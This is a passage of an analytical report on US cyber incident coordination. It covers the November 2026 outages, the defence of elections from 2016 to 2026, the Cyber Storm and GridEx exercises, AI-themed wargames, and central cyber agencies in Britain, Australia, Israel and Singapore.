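| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other big banks | A software bug |
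| 16 November | United Airlines' apps for pilots | A "technology issue" |
| 17 November | The NSA's classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for some users | An internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-in at Marriott hotels | A technical issue |

The air traffic failure did the most damage. Communications became unstable at 17 of the Federal Aviation Administration's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic, and the agency stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights, though the agency says the stoppage did not cause all of them.

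This was also the one case in which a federal agency acted quickly enough to matter. The FAA did not need to convene anyone because it runs the airspace, has the legal power to keep planes on the ground, and has controllers who have practised doing so. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told the House Homeland Security Committee that more than 4,000 planes landed without incident (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). He was defending his own administration, but safe landings are easy to verify. Afterwards the FAA disabled the same function on more than 60 other routers and paused installations, steps that CISA could only have recommended to a private company.

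### Did rushed patches cause them?

Many officials and experts blamed recent tech outages on patching. AI tools now find software flaws faster and more cheaply, so companies have to issue more emergency fixes, and a hurried fix can break something. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times the previous year's figure, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Banks and the NSA reportedly also linked the outages to rushed repairs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*).

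The theory fits some of the failures better than others. Microsoft's defect did come from a fix, but the company had installed it four months earlier. Load tests had missed the problem, partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, said AI tools had not caused the outage. The FAA was replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable, a long-overdue upgrade that has little to do with AI. Faster patching probably increases the number of failures overall, but nobody has published the evidence needed to say how many of these seven it caused.

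Slowing down would also be risky. Slammer and WannaCry spread through flaws that Microsoft had already patched, and GAO was describing the same race between administrators and attackers in 1989. A published fix can help attackers, as it did with Microsoft Exchange, while administrators hesitate to install it because it may contain errors. If AI tools help attackers exploit flaws faster, waiting becomes more dangerous, though rushing still breaks things.

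### What the government told the public

Officials were probably right in their central claim that the failures had separate technical causes. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told the committee on 18 November that the bureau's cyber teams had been involved "from day one" and had found no sign of malicious activity (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*).

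By then, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and Mullin had a credibility problem because each had offered varying explanations for the grounded flights. Mullin had said on television that AI may have been responsible, based on conversations with unnamed technology executives. Tangermann's hostile article, *Evidence Is Growing That the Massive Tech Outages Are Trump’s Fault* (2026), quotes Trump telling reporters, "It's life."

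At the hearing, the officials agreed on the conclusion but expressed different degrees of certainty. According to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*, Mullin was "98% confident" that foreign adversaries were not involved. Raia saw "no indication whatsoever" of an attack and promised more work "to be 120 percent sure".

Real attacks made the reassurance harder to believe. On 16 November, hackers planted malicious code on websites used by as many as 178 organisations, according to *NSA Down* (Skinner and Miller, 2026). *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) later noted that the Agriculture Department had also reported a cybersecurity incident affecting its systems. Neither incident undermines what officials said about the seven failures, but people can easily mistake "no coordinated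 attack" for "no attack".

A former CISA official told Sabin that the outages had exposed weaknesses in how the administration communicates about cybersecurity. Another CISA official expected the administration to "cede the narrative back to the companies", and in some ways it already had. Microsoft disclosed the date of the faulty fix, the share of capacity offline and why its tests had failed, far more than the NSA disclosed about its own network. However, few people outside Microsoft could check its account.

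Mullin's remedy was a call with companies about warning customers before a big upgrade, though he stressed that he was not pressuring anyone. Advance notice would help a bank or hospital schedule extra staff, and it might calm the public. It would not have helped with Microsoft's outage, which began four months after the change that caused it.

Nobody in government has published an account that examines the failures together. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have been asked to write one, but none of its three completed reports covered an accidental outage, and it still has no members. Lauren Zabierek, who used to work at CISA, told Hanson that software has "no standing equivalent" of a plane crash investigation.

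Two bills in Congress would create a board to investigate cyber incidents. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced one on 17 November that would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board with subpoena power in September. Markey's version looks stronger, because a board inside CISA would find it awkward to criticise CISA, and a board without subpoena power depends on voluntary cooperation from the company that failed. Both bills are in committee and will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them. For now, the FAA is investigating its ground stop alongside L3Harris, the contractor that was installing the router.

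## Why did the defence of the 2018 and 2020 elections go better?

Unlike responders to a worm, who get no warning, the people who defend an election know its date years ahead. American agencies used that time badly before the 2016 election and much better before the 2018 and 2020 elections.

In 2016 Russian hackers probed state election systems and copied voter records from Illinois, while Russian trolls posed as American voters online. Homeland Security offered the states help that summer, but it did not tell 21 of them that they had been targets until September 2017, more than ten months after the vote.

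### What changed after 2016

In January 2017 the Obama administration designated election systems as critical infrastructure, which made more federal money and help available, according to ABC News' *Hegseth directs military cyber forces to use 'every authorized asset'* (2026). States still ran their own elections, and no federal agency could order a county clerk to patch a server, so federal officials had to persuade clerks that federal help was worth having.

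General Paul Nakasone took charge of the NSA and Cyber Command in May 2018 and set up a joint team to work on Russian interference. For the 2020 vote it became the Election Security Group and covered Iran and China too. NSA analysts worked out who was behind a foreign campaign, and Cyber Command had the legal power to disrupt it. Andrew Schoka, who worked at the command in 2020, told Lyngaas, in *US cyber team hasn’t been activated yet to protect midterm elections*, that the group's work was the most impactful mission he took part in there. The team is a good argument for the dual hat, in which one officer leads both agencies, although two chiefs facing the same deadline might have managed as well.

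The rules also changed in August 2018. President Trump made it easier for the Secretary of Defense to approve cyber operations without a long White House review of each one. Congress authorised Cyber Command to respond to sustained Russian, Chinese, North Korean or Iranian cyberattacks, including attempts to influence American elections. Commanders could then settle most disputes about authority before polling day.

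Cyber Command used the new freedom to cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency on election day in November 2018 and for a day or so afterwards, The Washington Post reported in February 2019. The agency was a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts. Trump later confirmed the operation. A news outlet tied to the company admitted that some hard drives were ruined but called the attack a failure. The outage could not undo months of posts, but it kept the trolls quiet while officials counted votes, when a false story about the results might have done the most harm.

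Cyber Command also began sending teams abroad, at the invitation of other governments, to hunt for hostile software. Each team searches the host country's networks alongside local staff and brings back samples of what it finds. The first teams went to Ukraine, Montenegro and North Macedonia in 2018. Russian hackers often attack their neighbours with tools they may later use elsewhere, so samples found abroad can help security firms protect American networks. Nakasone called 2018 "a watershed year" for the command, according to ABC 17 News' *US conducted more than two dozen cyber operations targeting foreign threats*.

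CBS News (2021) reported that the command carried out 11 of these hunts in nine countries before the 2020 election. In his posture statement, Nakasone (2021) told senators about more than two dozen operations in all. He did not say what any of them achieved, so the number is a better measure of effort than of results.

At home, Homeland Security paid the non-profit Center for Internet Security to run an information-sharing centre for election offices, and thousands of state and local offices joined. Homeland Security also tested the security of their networks for free and rehearsed with them what to do if things went wrong. An earlier Homeland Security office did this work for the 2018 election. Congress created CISA, which often gets the credit, ten days after the vote.

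On polling day in 2020, the sharing centre ran a war room that sent its members updates at least every four hours, according to StateScoop. CISA also ran its own operations room. Defense One (2024) reported that by 2024 this room, in Arlington, Virginia, held FBI and Postal Service officials and ten regional election advisers. Unlike the manager in the water utility case, who had no such room to call, a clerk with a strange email or a bomb threat could report it once and reach most of the people who needed to know.

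### The emails from the "Proud Boys"

Two weeks before the 2020 election, Democratic voters in several states received emails that seemed to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. The senders knew the voters' personal details and threatened to come after them unless they voted for Trump. Reuters' *US intelligence agencies say Iran, Russia tried to interfere in election* dated the emails to Wednesday 21 October, but recipients in Florida had reported them the day before.

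| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September–October 2020 | Iranian hackers probed about 11 state voter websites and copied more than 100,000 voters' records from one |
| 20 October | Voters reported the first threatening emails |
| 21 October, evening | John Ratcliffe, the Director of National Intelligence, and Christopher Wray, the FBI director, publicly blamed Iran |
| 30 October | The FBI and CISA published technical details of how the hackers had obtained voter records |
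| 4 November | The hackers tried to get back into a company whose software dozens of newspapers used, and failed |
| November 2021 | Prosecutors charged two Iranians |

Officials took a little over a day to name the culprit, compared with more than three weeks for SolarWinds and almost eight months for NotPetya.

The agencies kept to roles close to those in PPD-41. CISA's director reminded voters that their ballots were secret, which was useful for frightened recipients to hear. The FBI investigated, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence made the announcement. Lyngaas reports that the joint election group oversaw operations against Iranian hackers who had meddled in the election. Officials have not said publicly which agency first identified Iran.

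The speed was partly luck. The hackers circulated a video to make their threats convincing, and it showed parts of their own computer screen, including file names and an internet address. A more careful group might have stayed anonymous past election day.

The FBI's warning to the newspaper software company depended less on luck. According to the later indictment, the Iranians broke into the company's network that autumn and tried to get back in the day after the vote, apparently to spread false stories about the election. They failed because the FBI had told the company about the break-in and the company had shut them out.

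In 2023, officials described another case from the 2020 election. While working on a foreign network, Cyber Command's staff found that a different group of Iranian hackers had got into the website an American city would use to report its results. They told CISA, which helped the city, and the command cut off the hackers' access. The site did not count votes, but false totals on election night could have caused a lot of trouble. Cyber Command's work abroad had uncovered an intrusion that neither the city nor CISA had noticed, a kind of backup that was missing in the SolarWinds case.

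### Which conditions helped?

The fixed election date helped most because it forced agencies to prepare. Unlike a PPD-41 coordination group, the election team had staff, plans and contacts months before any incident. A fixed date also shortens the argument over whether to watch an intruder or remove him. The FBI might want to watch a hacker in a voter database for three more weeks, but not if the election is two weeks away.

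Defenders also knew who was likely to attack, so the NSA could spend two years studying particular Russian units. It could not have done this for a worm by an unknown author. Focusing on a known adversary can also mislead defenders. Iran, not Russia, sent the most alarming emails of 2020, although the group had widened its list of adversaries by then.

Agencies had agreed on the mission in advance and practised it every two years with the same state officials. Nothing comparable existed for Salt Typhoon, where the carriers, the FCC and the FBI had no common deadline and no agreed definition of success.

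Senior backing was more mixed. Nakasone called election defence a "no-fail mission", according to the NSA (2022). Trump approved the operation against the troll farm but disliked hearing about Russian help for his own campaigns. The intelligence agencies' ombudsman found in January 2021 that "undue influence" had affected their work on election threats, according to Defense One. So commanders had firm support for acting against foreign hackers, but analysts had much less for telling the public about Russia. The attribution to Iran may have been easier because Ratcliffe could say that Iran was trying to damage Trump.

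### Did anyone try hard to break in?

Praise for the 2020 defence often rests on the fact that nothing terrible happened. That could also mean that nobody tried very hard.

The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) supports the doubt to some extent. The council had no indications that any foreign actor had tried to alter a technical part of the vote, such as registration or counting. It also saw no persistent Russian effort to get into election systems, unlike in 2016. The Russians may have stayed away because the defences had improved, because they feared retaliation, or because they thought spreading stories about Joe Biden took less effort. The council did not try to measure whether foreign activity affected the outcome.

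Russian intelligence was active during the 2020 election, with the SolarWinds intrusion under way throughout that autumn. The agencies that defended the election well missed that intrusion, so their success is weak evidence of how good they were at finding intruders in general.

The stronger evidence that the defence improved is how fast the agencies warned people, because that doesn't depend on how hard the attackers were trying. States waited more than ten months in 2016 and 2017 to learn that they had been targets. In 2020, voters learned in about a day who had threatened them. The FBI also warned the newspaper company in time, and CISA got to the city's website before the hackers could use it. There is less reason to credit Cyber Command's operation against Trickbot, since nobody knows whether the criminals planned to interfere with the vote.

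### How the system came apart

On 12 November 2020 CISA published a statement in which federal, state and industry election officials called the vote "the most secure in American history". CISA also ran a web page correcting false rumours about the count. On 17 November Trump, who was claiming widespread fraud, fired CISA's director, Christopher Krebs, by tweet and called his statement "highly inaccurate". In April 2025 Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs.

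The institutions lasted longer than Krebs did. CISA ran its operations room in every federal election through 2024, but in 2025 the second Trump administration took most of the system apart:

- **FBI:** In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the task force on foreign influence. Her memo gave the reasons as freeing resources for more pressing priorities and ending the risk of "weaponization".
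- **CISA:** The agency put election staff on leave and cut $10 million from two cybersecurity programmes, one of them the election sharing centre, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). It also laid off the field staff who inspected election offices, Axios' *Election security cutbacks force local officials to go it alone* (2025) reported.
- **Intelligence agencies:** Gabbard scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress had created to track foreign propaganda. Republicans had argued that its work suppressed conservatives' speech, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*.

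The free-speech argument is worth considering where officials were flagging Americans' posts to social media companies. It does not obviously apply to testing a county's firewall or sending clerks a list of hostile IP addresses, and the cuts also affected that work.

### The 2026 midterms

Preparations for November 2026 started late. Lyngaas reported that in March the intelligence agencies left election threats out of their annual assessment for the first time since Russia's 2016 operation. According to The Record, Rudd told senators on 28 April that he did not know whether anyone had set up the Election Security Group, though he thought it "really important" to do so. Gabbard had named two officials to coordinate intelligence on election threats, and officials expected the group to reconvene. It is not publicly clear whether or when it did.

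Senator Mark Warner identified distribution as the weak point. If the intelligence agencies found something, he asked, "where's the distribution model to get it out to the local election officials?" The 2020 arrangement had depended on CISA to pass on such findings.

On 22 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Cyber Command to use "every authorized asset" against foreign interference, in what ABC News described as a routine memo. Two days later CISA published a 13-page election security plan, 40 days before the vote and more than a month after Mullin had promised it. The plan described CISA's support for election officials as consistent, but several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that the security tests and live exercises CISA used to provide had not been available (*Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go*, 2026). Minnesota expected to spend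 about $250,000 on private testers.

Some states still wanted federal help. Arizona planned to accept it on election day, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*, but officials there and elsewhere said the cuts had weakened relationships and left smaller places without enough support. Others had reason to avoid it. By July, election officials had to choose between following federal directives they didn't trust and risking a criminal investigation, according to Johnson (2026) in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*. Officials who think the federal government may prosecute them are unlikely to report a break-in to it early.

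The New York Times expected CISA to be "largely absent" on election day, as quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Huseman's *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* (2026) reports that the vote on 3 November still ran smoothly, with small glitches and few major problems. A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at one Ohio polling place. DiMolfetta's *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (2026) describes failed hacking attempts against one state's election office and five spikes in traffic to its page for finding ballot drop boxes. It also reports that by 9:30 that night analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation.

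A quiet election day in 2026 does not show that the federal system was never needed. As in 2020, nobody knows how hard anyone tried to interfere. The evidence from 2026 may be slightly weaker, because with the FBI task force gone and CISA's room closed, fewer people were in a position to notice an influence operation and clerks had fewer places to report one. States had also kept much of what they gained in the past decade, including paper ballots almost everywhere and better-protected networks, which the Brennan Center (2026) credits for stronger elections. Those gains would make an attack on the count harder whatever CISA did.

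## What do national exercises reveal about coordination?

Federal and state officials practised defending elections together, and this seems to have helped. The country's two largest cyber exercises prepare for attacks that could come at any time. CISA runs Cyber Storm for many industries, and the electricity industry runs GridEx for the power grid. Both take place roughly every two years, and participants keep reporting the same problems, some for more than a decade, which is good evidence that the problems are real. Exercises are weaker evidence of how agencies would cope with an attack that nobody expected or that spread in minutes.

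### How a large exercise works

Planners write a scenario and break it into a long list of events, called "injects", each with a time and a recipient. One inject might be an email telling a utility's control room that a screen has frozen, and the next might be a call from someone playing a reporter.

PJM (2025), which runs the grid across 13 states and the District of Columbia, asked companies joining its part of the November 2025 GridEx to write one to three scripted events (injects) by the end of June. It set aside July and August to review them and scheduled the drill for 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on two consecutive days.

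During the exercise, people respond from their usual workplaces, but nobody touches a live system. A control team sends out the injects and plays anyone who isn't there, such as a supplier's help desk. For Cyber Storm, CISA also runs imitation news and social media for press officers to respond to. GridEx has an extra session in which senior executives and officials talk through the crisis.

Afterwards the organisers collect observers' notes and questionnaires, discuss the results with participants, and publish an after-action report with findings and recommendations.

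### Cyber Storm, 2006 to 2024

Homeland Security ran the first Cyber Storm in February 2006 with 500 participants, according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*. Fictional activists attacked energy, transport and technology companies and tried to undermine confidence in the government. Players handled individual attacks fairly well, but they tended to treat each one as separate and struggled to see the whole campaign. The department concluded that agencies and companies needed clearer roles and a common framework for responding.

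CISA's *Cyber Storm*, a history of the exercise series, describes the third exercise, in September 2010, as the main test of the first National Cyber Incident Response Plan. Seven cabinet departments, 11 states, 12 other countries and about 60 companies took part. The fictional attackers corrupted the systems that computers use to check whether a website or message is genuine, so players could not be sure what to trust. The Department of Homeland Security judged the plan sound but found its supporting procedures immature. Doubts about roles, along with companies' legal worries, still complicated cooperation.

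The latest Cyber Storm exercise with published findings took place over three days in April 2024. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) reports more than 2,200 participants from 35 federal departments and agencies, more than 100 companies, 13 states and 11 other countries. In the scenario, a group broke into badly configured cloud accounts and disrupted the food industry. Federal agencies jointly rated the incident's severity, consulted through the Cyber Response Group and formed a coordination group, though only notionally.

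Several of the complaints would be familiar to anyone who had worked on SolarWinds or Colonial Pipeline:

- **Contacts:** Many organisations didn't know whom to call, inside or outside their own walls, and lost time finding out.
- **Sensitive information:** State and company staff with security clearances said that federal agencies still would not share secret material with them. Industry information-sharing centres described passing a member's information to the government, only for the government to ask them not to share it with other members.
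- **Reporting:** Victims sent similar reports to several agencies and, in the exercise, heard nothing back.
- **Communications:** Some organisations lost their main way of communicating and had no second one on record.

Participants also agreed that deciding how to label information took too long, and that much of what officials treated as sensitive was already public or had come from private firms. Intelligence staff were among those who agreed, which makes the complaint more persuasive than if only companies had made it.

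CISA also concluded that participants did not understand the government's coordination procedures for significant incidents well. PPD-41 was nearly eight years old by then.

### GridEx, 2011 to 2025

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body that sets reliability rules for the grid, ran the first GridEx in November 2011. About 75 organisations rehearsed a cyberattack, and NERC concluded that utilities needed clearer guidance on sharing information. NERC's *GridEx II After-Action Report* (2014) advised utilities to find backup channels for a crisis and agree in advance how they would communicate with the government. It also recommended filtering and combining industry and government advisories so that staff could absorb them quickly.

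The third GridEx exercise, in November 2015, had 4,400 participants. In its scenario, terrorists attacked the grid's computers and sent gunmen into substations, leaving some cities without power for a long time. E&E News' *Grid attack exercise exposes threat-sharing issues* reports that participants had trouble handling information about the cyber threat and organising emergency help for the blacked-out cities. The sixth exercise, in 2021, again strained communications. HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks* quotes NERC's finding that a real failure could "essentially halt the grid restoration process".

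More than 370 organisations joined the eighth GridEx exercise in November 2025, up from about 250 two years earlier. In the scenario, a hostile state attacked the grid, and drones struck at a nuclear plant's switchyard and a transformer station. Utility Dive reported that participants found a "variety of guidance" from different agencies about which drone-detection equipment they could legally use. The Federal Aviation Administration treats a drone like any other aircraft, so a utility that brings one down risks a penalty. NERC's spokeswoman said utilities could deal with drones only once they were safely on the ground, which is "often too late".

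Drones fall outside PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident, but they pose much the same difficulty for a utility, which has to satisfy several agencies with different legal powers and needs one answer from them before an attack.

### Which problems keep coming back?

| Problem | Cyber Storm | GridEx | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing whom to contact, or who does what | 2006, 2010, 2024 | 2013 | Unsolved |
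| Slow or restricted sharing of threat information | 2010, 2024 | 2011, 2015 | Unsolved |
| Scattered or inconsistent government guidance | 2024 | 2013, 2025 | Unsolved |
| Communications that fail, with weak backups | 2024 | 2013, 2021, 2023 | Unsolved |
| Reporting the same incident to several agencies | 2024 | | Waiting for the rule under the 2022 reporting law |
| No common framework for responding | 2006 | | Fixed on paper by 2010, but poorly understood in 2024 |
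| Too few smaller utilities taking part | | Before 2025 | Much improved |

Conflicting public messages hurt the government in November 2026, but that problem is harder to trace through the two exercise series. Homeland Security did call for better planning of public communications after the 2006 exercise.

A finding can recur even if earlier participants learned from it, because CISA picks a new industry to concentrate on and invites newcomers. Some of the people who didn't know whom to call in 2024 may never have heard the earlier advice. But new participants don't explain the repeated complaints about sharing sensitive information, because the same federal agencies come back each time. Outside the exercises, 13 of the 21 federal and other organisations that GAO questioned in 2023 also described limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a problem.

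The organisers could not change the classification rules, and they did best with problems they could solve alone, such as how to bring in smaller utilities. Earlier GridEx reports had recommended doing so, and NERC's information-sharing centre built a cheaper way for them to take part, called "GridEx-in-a-Box". MRO, one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability, says it includes two short scenarios and ready-made injects. SecurityWeek reported that participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70 per cent in 2025.

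### Exercises with AI in the scenario

CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024, in which participants discussed what they would do without acting it out. The first, in June, brought more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies to a Microsoft office in Virginia. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second in San Francisco in September, with a scenario involving the financial industry.

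In January 2025 CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which came out of the exercises. It gives companies checklists of what to report about a flaw or an incident in an AI system and explains what CISA will do with the information. Reporting is voluntary, and the playbook relies on the legal protections in the 2015 information-sharing law. It mostly treats AI systems as targets of attack, so it would be less useful to a company whose own AI system was attacking others.

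The Army's 2026 exercise was about speed. Executives from 14 technology firms met Army officers and Cyber Command staff to discuss a fictional 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific, in which an enemy used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a seminar in which each executive made suggestions and officers asked questions. Participants did not simulate the attack step by step.

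Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, came away thinking that the Army must decide how much risk to accept from AI agents that act without a person's approval. His staff are developing a scale that would give the agents more freedom in wartime than in peacetime. The Army also plans to buy some existing tools quickly and test them with two cyber defence units.

Settling limits in advance is sensible, and the Army can do it because it defends its own networks. CISA could not do this for a water company, which would first have to agree to let an AI agent disconnect its pumps.

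CSIS, a Washington think tank, had members of two House committees play the American side in a game on 21 July 2026. An AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as the software that schedules cargo. A side won a target by having three more tokens on it than its opponent.

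The Americans spread their defences widely in all three moves. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then also attacked the technology firms that connect shippers with their customers, and finally tampered with the data that logistics software uses to make decisions.

CSIS praises the agent for finding weak spots, but the rules probably helped. Red Kraken appears to have placed its tokens after seeing where the Americans had put theirs. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on every target. Seeing this, an attacker could put five on each of four targets and win all four, while the defenders would win none because a lead of two isn't enough to win a target. A fairly simple program could do that. CSIS did not report a comparison with human players playing Beijing, which would have helped separate the agent's skill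 from the advantage of moving second.

The game also provides little evidence about coordination. The legislators played the US government as one team, so nobody had to persuade the FBI to stop watching an intruder or a port operator to let CISA in. RAND, a research institute, has run exercises closer to that problem, with an AI system as the adversary.

### What exercises can't test

Exercises move at the planners' pace. If a player spends 20 minutes looking for a phone number, the attack usually doesn't advance until the planners introduce the next scripted event. A drill that runs from nine to five cannot reproduce the Slammer worm, which spread within minutes in the middle of the night. Planners also discourage surprises. During the first Cyber Storm, some players attacked the computers running the exercise, and the organisers emailed everyone telling them to stop, the Associated Press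 reported in 2008. An AI agent that reacts to the players, as Red Kraken did, could make future exercises less predictable.

Participants also learn from an inject that something is wrong. The agencies' worst failure in SolarWinds was not noticing the intruders, and an exercise that begins with an alarm can't test whether agencies would detect an intrusion.

Participation in the exercises is also voluntary, and utilities using GridEx's ready-made injects can leave out any that don't suit them. Organisations that volunteer are probably better prepared than those that don't, so the findings may understate the problems. The manager in the water utility case, for example, might never have taken part in an exercise.

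Follow-up is mostly voluntary too. CISA's 2024 recommendations came from participants and are worded as things organisations "should" do, but no one, including CISA, can make a company follow them. After the 2023 GridEx, Manny Cancel, then head of the grid's information-sharing centre, told reporters that lessons are no use "if we don’t put them into practice", according to Daily Energy Insider. Some companies had already begun to do so.

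The public learns even less from the National Level Exercises, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs every two years with federal agencies, states and private organisations. FEMA does not release the results. The current exercise began in April 2026, lasts into 2027 and involves simulated terrorist cyberattacks on infrastructure, according to Legis1, a legislative news service summarising a Congressional Research Service report. FEMA has added a system for tracking lessons since GAO criticised it in 2020, but the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress check whether the system works. The Energy and Health departments run separate large exercises, and no rule requires them to coordinate these with FEMA's, so an agency may never hear what another learned.

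Nobody seems to have checked whether organisations that take part in national exercises respond better to real incidents than similar ones that don't. The CrowdStrike failure came three months after Cyber Storm IX, and researchers could have compared how quickly participating companies and others of similar size recovered. That comparison would be imperfect, since better-prepared companies may be more likely to sign up. Without it, the case for exercises rests largely on participants' own accounts, such as a state agency representative's statement to CISA that Cyber Storm had improved the agency's posture "tenfold", which is hard to take literally.

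### Should exercises have a pass mark?

Most of these exercises produce advice without passing or failing anyone. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (October 2026), Kathy Hsu proposed a stricter approach. Agencies and companies would agree beforehand on what counts as success, time each decision, and assign someone to correct each weakness. They would then repeat the test to check that the corrections worked.

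She gives the example of a security team that spots a stolen password in use, but whose analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. The warning sent to a federal partner also lacks the technical evidence the partner needs. One team might call this a success because it detected the intruder, but under shared criteria it would be a failure because nobody contained the attack.

A test of the water utilities might measure how many of the 40 could reach a person with authority to disconnect the chlorine controls within half an hour of an FBI call, and how many received the hostile addresses in a form they could use. Officials could compare those numbers from one test to the next, which they can't do with a finding that communication "needs improvement". Such a test would also be timely, because the FBI aims under its new cyber strategy to cut the time it takes to warn victims from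 days to hours, and from hours to minutes, and a faster warning does little good if the person who receives it can't act on it.

The proposal's main weakness is that companies would have to record their own failures. Hsu suggests that partners agree on how much detail to share while protecting sensitive findings. Company lawyers may still worry that a poor score will reach a regulator or a court, as they do when reporting real incidents. Agencies could make the proposal easier to accept by publishing their own times first, including how long they took to declassify a warning.

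## Do countries with one central cyber agency respond better?

American exercises repeatedly show that some people don't know whom to call, and several governments have created a single national cyber agency to solve that problem. There is no good evidence that their countries recover from attacks any faster. None of them has given one agency the whole job, either. Police investigate separately in all five of the foreign countries below, and the countries differ more in who can give a company an order and who speaks to the public.

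| Country | Technical response | Investigation | Who can order a company to act | Who usually speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | National Cyber Security Centre | National Crime Agency and regional police | Sector regulators, not the centre | The centre, or ministers in a major incident |
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate | Australian Federal Police | Home Affairs department, if its minister agrees | National Cyber Security Coordinator |
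| Israel | National Cyber Directorate | Police and the security service | The directorate, for listed critical operators | The directorate |
| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency | Police | The agency's chief | The agency and its minister |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), with each state running its own networks | State and federal police | BSI, for telecoms and critical operators | BSI's president and state ministries |
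| United States | CISA | FBI | Sector regulators | Several officials, depending on the incident |

### Britain and Australia

Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre in October 2016, about two months after Obama signed PPD-41. The centre is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, so its staff can use secret intelligence without asking another department. In the water utility case, the argument about releasing the list of hostile servers would take place inside GCHQ, and its chief could settle it. That is quicker, but the chief has the same conflict of interest as Clayton, because GCHQ also spies on foreign hackers.

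Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cannot order a company to do anything. Sector regulators can, and they can fine operators of essential services up to £17 million for poor security. The government introduced a bill in November 2025 that would bring more companies under these rules and let ministers give directions on national security grounds. Having a central agency also didn't make it clear, at least at first, whom to call. English hospitals were still unsure when WannaCry hit, seven months after the centre opened.

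Australia added a coordinator instead of merging its agencies. In September and October 2022, hackers stole the records of nearly 10 million customers from the telephone company Optus, and about as many from the health insurer Medibank. Australia already had a technical agency and a federal police force, but ministers found that it had no one to deal with the consequences, such as replacing people's identity documents and warning banks about fraud. In 2023 they appointed a National Cyber Security Coordinator to do that work and speak for the government. The coordinator does not command the technical agency or the police.

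Australian officials have stronger powers over private companies than American officials do. After a serious attack on critical infrastructure, the Home Affairs minister can authorise the department to demand information from a company or order it to take a specific action. As a last resort, and with the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, the department can ask the Australian Signals Directorate to intervene in the company's systems. There seems to be no public case of officials using that last power. A 2024 law also restricts how regulators can use what a company tells the coordinator, which should reassure the lawyers who make victims reluctant to call.

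In November 2023 the port operator DP World, which handles about 40 per cent of Australia's container trade, found an intruder and cut its terminals off from the internet. It was an early test for the coordinator, who convened the agencies and briefed the public that weekend. The ports reopened after three days. The public had a clear spokesman, but DP World had contained the intrusion itself, much as Colonial Pipeline did.

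### Israel and Singapore

Israel's National Cyber Directorate reports to the prime minister, runs a telephone hotline for victims and can give binding instructions to listed critical operators. A 2018 bill to widen its powers over private companies stalled after privacy objections. Temporary wartime rules adopted in December 2023 let officials order hosting and digital service companies to act against a severe attack.

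In April 2020 hackers, reportedly Iranian, tried to get into the control systems of Israeli water and sewage plants. Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the national water authority told operators to change the passwords on those systems immediately, or to disconnect them if they couldn't. The attack did little damage. It is hard to tell how much the directorate's central position helped, because Israeli operators expect attacks and have good reason to follow such advice quickly.

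Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has the most power of the five. Its chief also holds the legal post of Commissioner of Cybersecurity. In a serious incident, the commissioner's officers can order anyone with an affected computer to remove malicious software, install updates or disconnect the machine.

Two cases give a mixed picture of how well a central agency works. In 2018 hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, a public hospital group in Singapore. Administrators noticed suspicious activity on 4 July, but the central agency couldn't use its strong legal powers until it heard of the activity on 10 July. A public inquiry blamed staff who had failed to report what they saw.

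The other case resembles Salt Typhoon. In February 2026 the agency disclosed that a spy group had targeted all four of Singapore's main telecoms operators. More than 100 people from six government bodies had worked with the operators for about eleven months, closing off the intruders' ways in. American carriers, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves when their networks are clean. Singaporean officials reported no disruption and no sign of stolen customer records, but the only account comes from the government, which had kept the operators' involvement quiet for months.

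### Germany

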